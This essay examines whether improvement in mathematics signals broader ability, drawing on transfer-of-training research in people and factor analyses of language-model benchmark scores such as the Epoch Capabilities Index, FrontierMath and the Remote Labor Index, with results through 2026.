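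The study by Schmiedek and colleagues shows that correlations between abilities across people are a poor guide to how abilities change within one person. It cannot show how far the benefits of a long mathematics course would spread, because it measured daily fluctuations rather than years of learning, and its nine tasks included no mathematics or ordinary reasoning problems. The researchers accept that abilities may become correlated through long development.

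### Skill bought with training data

The AI researcher François Chollet made a similar argument about machines in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He distinguished skill, how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, how efficiently it acquires new skills given its prior knowledge and amount of experience. In this sense, someone who reaches a chess rating of 2,000 after 500 games has shown more intelligence than someone who needed 50,000.

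Chollet argued that a high score on any fixed task cannot demonstrate intelligence, because developers can produce skill at the task with built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at chess is some evidence of general ability in people, because they have limited time and must learn the game with the same mind they use for everything else. A chess program has neither limit. One of Chollet's examples was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

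In the earlier notation, a developer with enough data can raise *u* almost without limit. The correlation between X and Y was measured in people, who could not do that, so it is weak evidence about systems whose developers can.

Some objections to Chollet's definition are reasonable. Measuring efficiency requires counting a system's experience, and it is unclear how to count the trillions of words a language model reads in pretraining when the task is to prove a theorem. Skill that comes from extensive training can be as useful as any other. If developers train a model on enough different skills, or on data varied enough that it has to learn methods common to many fields, the result may be hard to distinguish from general ability. Memorized answers also cannot explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because no earlier proof existed. Anthropic's model must have gone well beyond its training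 examples, at least within mathematics.

Chollet's argument implies that a mathematics score, however high, cannot show whether mathematics training improves other abilities.

### Knowing what the training changed

The employer's argument becomes sound if the second premise says more:

1. Mathematics and report writing both depend on a shared ability, and an increase in that ability improves both.
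2. The course raised the employee's mathematics score by increasing that ability.
3. Therefore the employee now writes better reports, unless the course harmed something else that report writing needs.

The new second premise is hard to establish. Knowing what the course taught helps. If it taught tricks for one examination, most of the gain probably belongs to *u*. If it taught people to check each step of an argument, more of the gain may belong to *g*. But Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments, and the brain-training trials after them, suggest that such guesses are often too optimistic. Gains on a wide range of other tests are better evidence, provided that the tests still measure the same abilities and that the course did not teach them directly. That condition is hard to meet for language models. Gains across the board would also follow from either of Burnham's explanations of their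 scores. His "deep" explanation amounts to saying that developers mostly raise *g*, and his "contingent" one that they raise *u* and *v* separately but at the same time.

The employer could separate the two with an experiment, giving the course to a randomly chosen half of the staff and comparing the two halves' reports some months later. If the trained half gained a point in mathematics and 0.1 in report writing, *p* is about 0.1, even if the two abilities correlate at 0.8 among the staff. That estimate applies only to this course, so another course that raised mathematics scores by the same amount would need its own test.

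## The general factor in language-model test scores

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis on language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Almost all pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, usually more strongly than mental tests do among people. The correlation claim therefore holds, and models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at other things. The implications depend on the cause, which is hard to isolate.

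### Analyses of many models

One of the largest analyses is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), which they later updated with scores from March 2024. They began with 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates, partly by comparing names. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common-sense reasoning, and specialist knowledge such as law and medicine. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests among people. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with a typical 40 to 50% for people.

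The test with the highest loading, at 0.96, was a set of questions on statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. Scores on it correlated at 0.86 with scores on health and medicine, but at only 0.63 with scores on elementary mathematics. The gap remains after Spearman's correction for measurement error, which raises the correlations to about 0.91 and 0.70. The first two sets of scores may both have depended mostly on how much text a model had absorbed.

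Ilić and Gignac suggest that test scores correlate more strongly in language models than in people partly because the models' tests are more reliable. A model does not get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac also acknowledge that none of their tests measured spatial ability, and that using such similar tests probably inflated the general factor.

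Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found a weaker pattern across 29 models and 27 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and text prediction, explained 82% of the variance. Two mathematics benchmarks had loadings of 0.96 and 0.86 on the reasoning factor and close to zero on the other two. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on text prediction, so a change that improves one ability may harm another. The sample was small for so many tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly.

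The number of factors also depends on how analysts decide which ones to keep. A strict method called parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than nearly all the factors that random data of the same size would produce. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a study that used looser rules and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu's own parallel analysis kept one.

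Zhu used a leaderboard snapshot from 6 July 2026 with 421 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. Among these, the average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. The benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding information in long texts, following instructions, and tasks meant to resemble paid work, but Zhu lists no mathematics category. The result is therefore good evidence of a general factor in 2026 models, but it doesn't show how closely mathematics is tied to that factor.

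Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI's note on its method gives the last two figures in the opposite order, but the order here is more likely to be right because Epoch AI also describes the correlations as nearly as high across categories as within them. Some pairs had only five models in common. With five models, a rank correlation has to reach 0.9 before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the median is more trustworthy than the correlations for individual pairs.

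In November 2025 Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were positive and fairly even across all the benchmarks. Among the most heavily weighted, they ranged from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its weights were positive for benchmarks of office tasks and computer use, and negative for video understanding and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

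### One number for each model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the strength of these correlations to put all models on one scale. An average score would not work, because models rarely take the same tests. Developers did not run the models of 2020 on today's hard benchmarks, and few still run new models on the easy benchmarks of 2020. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead fitted one equation to all the scores at once:

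score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The table applies the equation to an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 2, using three capability values that Ho and colleagues estimated.

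| Model | *C* | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 79% |

A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that bring the expected scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks linked the two. Adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* would not change any expected score, so the researchers fixed the difficulty of one benchmark at zero.

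The public version of the index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and Epoch AI has rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

One number per model reproduces the scores fairly well. The equation explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures overstate the fit because Ho and colleagues had used the same scores to fit the equation. A better check used results from outside the index. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the index and the logarithm of these lengths for about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained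 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data.

Zhu tested how well a model's average score predicts its score on a missing benchmark. He removed one benchmark, averaged each model's standardised scores on the other 11, and used four-fifths of the models to learn how that average related to the removed benchmark. He then predicted the scores of the remaining fifth. For the four benchmarks that resemble paid work, the average explained 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for release date and scale alone. Using three factors instead of the average raised the figure to 81%. The three factors did better with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

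A typical prediction from the single average still missed by 0.47 standard deviations. The errors also followed a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability implied on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

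A more serious limitation for forecasting is that the equation is least reliable for a model that has improved in an unusual way. Suppose a developer finds a method that helps only with mathematics. The new model's mathematics scores will raise its estimated *C*, and the equation will then predict higher scores in law as well, because it assumes a single capability. That assumption works for most missing scores because most models have improved in many areas together.

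### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer used 39 models from 2019 to 2025 to study whether the general factor has changed over time. For one comparison, he divided the models into four periods and used four benchmarks: MMLU (knowledge of many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (writing short programs). The table includes only models with scores on all four.

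| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, every ability improved together in 2023 because all the companies were following the same recipe of larger models and more data. Later they specialised, and in late 2024 they released reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. These models improved most at hard mathematics and science.

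The explanation is plausible, but the last row cannot support it. Krakauer says that four models are too few for a statistical test. For the third period, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the seven models, which destroys any real correlation, and the first component still accounted for at least 64% of the variance in 5% of the shuffles. With four models, chance would produce such a share even more often, so the 64% means little. Four models are also too few to rule out a general factor as strong as before. Some of the later correlations may have weakened because benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as scores approach 100%.

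A comparison of the second and third periods is somewhat better evidence. With a fifth benchmark added and seven models in each period, the general factor's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer tested for a general factor in each period and found one in both, but he did not test whether the drop could be due to chance. By July 2026, well after reasoning models arrived, Zhu found a share of 79% among 96 configurations. He used different benchmarks, so his figure is not strictly comparable with Krakauer's, but the general factor had clearly not disappeared.

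### Scores that share only a trend

The most obvious way to get a misleading general factor is to mix old and new models. Suppose that benchmarks A and B measure two unrelated abilities, and that developers improve both steadily by separate work. A model's scores are then

A = *T* + *a* and B = *T* + *b*

where *T* depends only on the release date, and *a* and *b* are unrelated variations, or noise, each with a variance of 1. If *T* has variance *V*, the correlation between A and B is *V*/(*V* + 1). With a trend variance of 4 it is 0.8, and with a trend variance of 0.25 it is 0.2.

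*V* depends on which models the researcher includes. If release dates are spread evenly over *L* years and scores rise by one unit a year, *V* is *L*²/12.

| Release dates spread over | Variance of the trend | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5.7 years | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 6.9 years | 4 | 0.80 |

The benchmarks and abilities are the same in every row. The middle row reproduces Epoch AI's median correlation even though the benchmarks share no ability. As with *u* in the earlier example, a breakthrough that raised only *a* would not change B's trend.

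Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's results include models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another benchmark, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those on other benchmarks.

Researchers can subtract the trend and see what remains. Nothing would remain in the example, but much remains in real data. Krakauer and Zhu removed the effect of release date. Model size tends to grow over time, and Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, removed its effect from scores on 19 reasoning tasks.

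| Analysis | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns, 19 tasks | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

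All four figures fell by between a seventh and a quarter. The drop Zhu found is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. The drop was 24 points when he kept one row for each underlying model instead of one for each reasoning setting.

The trend therefore explains part of the general factor but not all of it. The adjusted figures could be too low, because if developers have been raising one general ability year by year, subtracting the trend subtracts that ability as well. They could also be too high, because Krakauer removed a straight-line trend, which leaves any shared speeding up or slowing down in the data. Differences in the companies' budgets also remain, and these can produce a correlation on their own.

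### Copies, gaps and leaks

All large language models learn from much the same internet text, which Krakauer lists as a possible source of the correlations. But training data can explain why some models score higher than others only where it differs between them. A developer that collects twice as much text, or cleans it better, probably improves its model's scores in history, law and mathematics together, and a general factor would appear even if the model stored each subject separately.

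Another possible problem is that many of the models on Hugging Face are modified versions of a few originals, and Ilić and Gignac's filtering by name cannot have removed them all. A group of near-copies counts as many observations when it is closer to one. However, copies do not seem to be producing the factor. Ilić and Gignac got similar results from larger samples with looser filtering, and when Zhu reduced his sample to one row for each underlying model, the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90%.

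The effect of missing scores is harder to assess. Burnham left out models with fewer than eight scores and estimated each remaining missing score from the five models whose other scores were closest. This method assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on the rest, so it probably strengthens whichever dimension is already dominant. Zhu estimated no missing scores, so he could use only the 96 of his 421 configurations that had been run on every test, and these were mostly prominent ones. Developers also choose which results to publish. Epoch AI reduces that bias by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards.

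Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. It could make the general factor look weaker or stronger. If one benchmark's questions leak, some models will do well on that benchmark alone, which weakens its correlation with the others. If some developers tune their models to many popular benchmarks and others do not, the tuned models will do better on all of them, which looks like general ability. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do more of this tuning. Zhu cites his earlier work, in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998). That result covers only contamination that someone had detected.

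### What the benchmarks measure

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Kearns points out that researchers often report a high score on a mathematics benchmark as mathematical ability, even though the benchmark's answers may have leaked or be mislabeled, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can alter a model's score considerably. People who use a model to prepare their taxes care about its mathematical ability rather than its benchmark score.

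Kearns applied this criticism to the general factor. In his simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. He concluded that researchers who thought they had found general ability had largely measured the number of weights in a model. In an alternative analysis, he included size in the statistical model and used a logistic curve to relate ability to scores. This gave three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

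His results support only part of this conclusion. He obtained almost the same three factors when he used the logistic curve without including model size, so the single dominant factor disappeared because of the curve. Size also explained 38% to 55% of the variation in each of the three factors. When Zhu applied a similar logistic transformation to newer models, the first factor's share rose to 92%. The number of factors seems to depend on the tasks and the statistical model as much as on the language models. Kearns's finding that correlations between tasks weaken after adjusting for size does not depend on these choices and is the stronger part of his case.

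Kearns also tested how well his method predicts scores. He estimated models' abilities from 18 tasks, then used the weaker 80% of models' scores on the remaining task to predict those of the strongest 20%. His method had a lower average error than principal components (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. Predicting from model size alone was much worse, with an error of 3.56, so the factors must measure more than size.

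The ADeLe Team, whose evaluation method Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, objects to any factor analysis of models. It argues that the method suits people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists have spent decades assembling varied tests, and that neither condition holds for AI. Factor analysis cannot detect an ability that all the models of one generation have, or all lack, because that ability does not contribute to the differences between them, yet the next generation may differ in exactly that ability.

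A strong general factor in benchmark scores is compatible with a weakness that nearly all models share. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use with patients and volunteers. In one, the player searches a grid of boxes for a hidden token, which never returns to a box where it has already been. People scored 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures, without any record of their earlier moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a full record, averaged 0.41 over three attempts that varied widely. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on a version with pictures only and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description.

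This also answers an argument by the ADeLe Team that language models cannot be strikingly uneven if they have only one to three underlying abilities. The factors describe how models differ from one another, while the unevenness is mostly a pattern the models share. If every model were ten times better at algebra than at reading maps, and some models were simply better than others at both, a single factor would explain all the differences between models.

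The ADeLe Team makes two further criticisms of Epoch AI's work. The first is that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. This is overstated, because the benchmarks with the largest weights also cover software repair, computer-aided design and video games, though very few of them test open-ended work without a checkable answer. The second is that the ECI's scale is unstable, because each model's value depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data. Epoch AI acknowledges that values may shift slightly as it adds results. Ho and colleagues mention a related weakness, that splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence on the index even though the models would have answered the same questions.

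The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different sciences. Annotators rate how much of each ability a question demands, and a model's results on the rated questions are then used to estimate its level on each ability. The team used these ratings to compare the abilities that the makers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with the abilities the questions demanded. The overlap was at most 40%, and it was zero for nine benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, it was 33% and 17%.

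The method also predicts which individual questions a model will get right. The team took pairs of questions, one that a model had answered correctly and one that it had not, and checked how often the method had given the model a better chance on the first. For 15 models, this happened between 73% and 85% of the time on kinds of task that were new to the method, where guessing would give 50%. The ECI predicts only average scores on whole benchmarks, so the two results are not directly comparable. The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team says the method needs updating. The method would be better than the ECI for checking whether a gain in mathematics extended to, say, reading comprehension, because it does not assume that the two rise together.

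### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham describes two worlds that would both produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, a model can have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of this work because customers want models that can handle many kinds of tasks. Burnham notes that benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

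He finds precedents for both worlds. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep world, because training them only to predict the next word of web text made them better than specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks.

Burnham counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and multi-step work, and its models came to lead in those areas without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. If raising one ability improved everything, this gap should not have appeared. But the component was close to what chance would produce, and the gap could also appear in a moderately deep world, where most of a gain spreads but some does not. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified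 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had worked out with Claude, so the weakness in mathematics was not permanent. The proof does not favour either explanation, since Anthropic may have worked on mathematics separately or raised a general ability.

He thinks developers' spending might be stronger evidence. They invest heavily in specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would be wasteful if gains in one area spread freely to the rest. But a developer might also pay for varied environments because training on them improves general ability, so the spending is consistent with the deep world too.

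Burnham proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, that has not leaked into training data, and that developers have not targeted. Scores on it should correlate strongly with the general component in the deep world, but only weakly in the contingent world, where no developer would have done the work needed to score well. He sees two practical problems. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so the well-known "unusual" benchmarks are a biased selection.

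The psychological tests that Haznitrama and colleagues used come fairly close to this. Scores on them correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts, but the tests also measured something distinct. The failures with pictures suggest that strength in text does not carry over fully. Their versions of the tests were new, but the originals are decades old, and developers may have trained on similar puzzles. Only ten models took the tests, so the correlation is estimated imprecisely.

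Even a strong correlation on a truly unusual benchmark in Burnham's test would not show that mathematics training improves performance on untargeted tasks. A larger model trained on more text may do better on such a task because the text happened to contain something relevant. That would be a general benefit of scale, which mathematics training might not provide.

In a deep world, a jump in mathematics would be a sign that general ability had risen, and other scores should soon follow. In a contingent world, other scores would rise only where developers also invested. Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." He expects broad improvement to continue in that case too, as long as industry growth pays for it, but without much help from generalisation.

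## Where mathematics and other abilities separate in language models

The period from July 2025 to December 2026 is close to a natural experiment on Burnham's two explanations, because models went from failing almost every problem on one of the hardest mathematics tests to solving nearly all of them while researchers tracked many other abilities.

### Scores from July 2025 to December 2026

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of expert-level math problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. That autumn GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 was at about 75% and Claude Fable 5 at 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September, in results from OpenAI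 that the software company Vellum reproduced. Epoch AI revised the tier during this period, so the earliest and latest scores do not cover exactly the same problems.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, so its models might have seen some answers. Such exposure does not explain the early gains, because five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

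The table compares the rise in Tier 4 with six other measures. Several of these tests came out after July 2025, so the earlier scores have different dates.

| Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| General ECI | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 58.6% (GPT-5.5 Pro, spring 2026) | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
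| METR's time horizon | Nearly 2 hours (o3, April 2025) | More than 10 hours (Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (abstract puzzles) | – | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index (paid freelance work) | 2.5% (October 2025) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
| EBR-bench (learning from experience) | No gain from practice (July 2026) | Gains almost as large as people's (Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models, late 2026) |

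Some rows are more reliable than others. The software scores come from LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. They compare models that rival companies released within a few months of each other, so they are weak evidence about the trend since 2025. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks in its test that take eight hours or more, to 31, in January 2026, but it had timed people on only five of them, so its estimates for the best models are rough.

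ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and requires it to work out the rules. Astra's score depended heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for a set-up in which Astra carried forward notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% for one that also preserved its earlier reasoning. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote out the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand, which looks like a mathematical habit applied outside mathematics. But OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether that training or the mathematical habit explains the result.

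Percentages on different tests cannot show which ability improved most. The equation behind the ECI gives a test a steeper slope when its questions are all about equally hard. Suppose a model scores 5% on two tests, one with a slope of 0.28 per ECI point and the other with a slope of 0.1. If the model's ability rises by 24 ECI points, its score rises to 98% on the first test and 37% on the second. The gap between Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index could therefore be large even if mathematics and freelance work had improved equally.

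The ECI's single scale shows no jump comparable to the one in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 130 in June 2024 to 150 by August 2025, about 18 points a year, and then to 174 by November 2026, about 19 points a year. The rise may have sped up at the end. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models.

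Mathematics did not necessarily cause the rises in the other rows. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and developers' growing use of RL, which could have improved mathematics, software and computer use separately. Comparing Astra with earlier OpenAI models cannot isolate the effect of mathematics either, because OpenAI credits Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment.

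When mathematics scores rise, an ability whose score stays flat is more informative than one whose score also rises, because whatever improved mathematics did not improve that ability.

### Paid work and open-ended tasks

The score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) described as a significant improvement. The index contains 240 real projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). A model attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare its work with a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The score is the share of projects on which the model's work is at least as good.

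The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 matched a professional on 16.1% of the freelance projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. GPT-5.5 could solve about three-quarters of the Tier 4 mathematics problems. Part of the gap between its two scores may have little to do with reasoning, because many of the projects require three-dimensional models, images or sound.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which depends less on such media. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham gave six models 11 tasks, with roughly the information a new employee would get and one attempt at each task. The models did best on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended work, such as designing an informative experiment or interpreting its results. No model reliably met Epoch AI's standard. Hong (2026) repeated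 the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and again found that none met the standard, including the two that led the ECI.

The sample is small, with only eleven tasks at one organisation, and the judges knew exactly what they wanted from an employee. Still, the pattern is consistent with the fact that developers rely on answers a program can check, which experimental design does not provide.

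Evidence from a much wider range of jobs also shows no sudden jump. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI performed on over 6,000 text-based tasks, drawn from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found little evidence of abrupt gains on narrow groups of tasks. Performance mostly improved steadily and across many tasks at once. They published in July 2026, after models had made most of their gains on Tier 4 but before Astra.

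### An index for each subject

Epoch AI also calculates the ECI for single subjects, which shows more directly whether a model is unusually strong at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed at their values from the general index and re-estimates a model's capability from its mathematics scores alone or its software scores alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well than that model on other benchmarks.

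These were the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Not given | 167 |

The general index includes the mathematics benchmarks, so the four-point gap between Astra's mathematics and general scores understates how far its mathematics is ahead of its other abilities. If mathematics made up a quarter of the evidence behind the general score of 166, the rest would have to average about 165, and the gap would be five points. Even Astra's six-point gap between mathematics and software equals only about four months of progress at the recent rate of 19 points a year. Astra is somewhat better at mathematics than at software, but by much less than one might infer from the Tier 4 scores alone.

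A gap this small could also be noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the general score of an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, ran from 151.5 to 158.4. Scores for a single subject rest on fewer benchmarks, sometimes only two. By October, Astra's general score had risen from 166 to 169 and Fable 5.1's from 164 to 166, probably because Epoch AI had added results. These revisions are about as large as some of the gaps.

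Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's strength in software had lasted through most generations. Its shortfall in mathematics may be narrowing, since it was at most one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and larger for earlier models. Because the tilt toward software recurs across models, chance is a less likely explanation for the Claude component that Burnham found.

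The later Fable models show the same tilt. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both scored 87.8% on Tier 4, while the general score was 161 for Fable 5 in June and 164 for Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic seems to have improved the model's other abilities but not its performance on the hardest mathematics, although Epoch AI's revisions could account for some of the three-point difference.

Models can also improve at one kind of coding without improving at another. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, compared Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 56% to Sol's 37% on one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench, but 68% to Sol's 72% on another, DeepSWE.

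Because Epoch AI rescales each subject index to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, the subject indexes cannot show whether mathematics has improved faster than software over several years. They can still show a sudden jump in one subject, or that one company's models are relatively strong in it.

### Four abilities instead of one

The ECI gives each model a single capability score, which works poorly when people are added to the comparison. Most people do almost perfectly on simple abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can reproduce both patterns. In September 2026, researchers therefore extended the index to four abilities and included nine groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts.

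Each benchmark in their model has a difficulty *d* and four weights, *a*₁ to *a*₄, for how much it draws on each ability *θ*:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, and *c* is the score expected from guessing, such as 0.25 on a test with four options per question. Because the weighted abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers fitted the equation without defining the four abilities in advance, then named each one after the benchmarks that drew on it most exclusively.

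| Ability | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (puzzles) | Above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | FrontierMath, GPQA and WMDP (science questions) | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
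| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and others | Unclear, because few recent models have taken these tests |

FrontierMath groups with science questions rather than with abstract puzzles or long tasks. This is surprising if mathematics is mainly a test of reasoning, but it resembles the close link that Ilić and Gignac found between advanced mathematics and medicine. One possible explanation is that hard mathematics problems, like hard science questions, depend heavily on knowledge. Another is that the same companies improved both at the same time.

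Every model since 2023 has been ahead of people on the science ability, which the researchers attribute mostly to breadth of recall. The comparison rests largely on science questions, so it does not show that the models were better mathematicians than every expert. On the hardest version of GPQA, experts scored 81% and the best model scored 95%. On a test about hazardous chemistry, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

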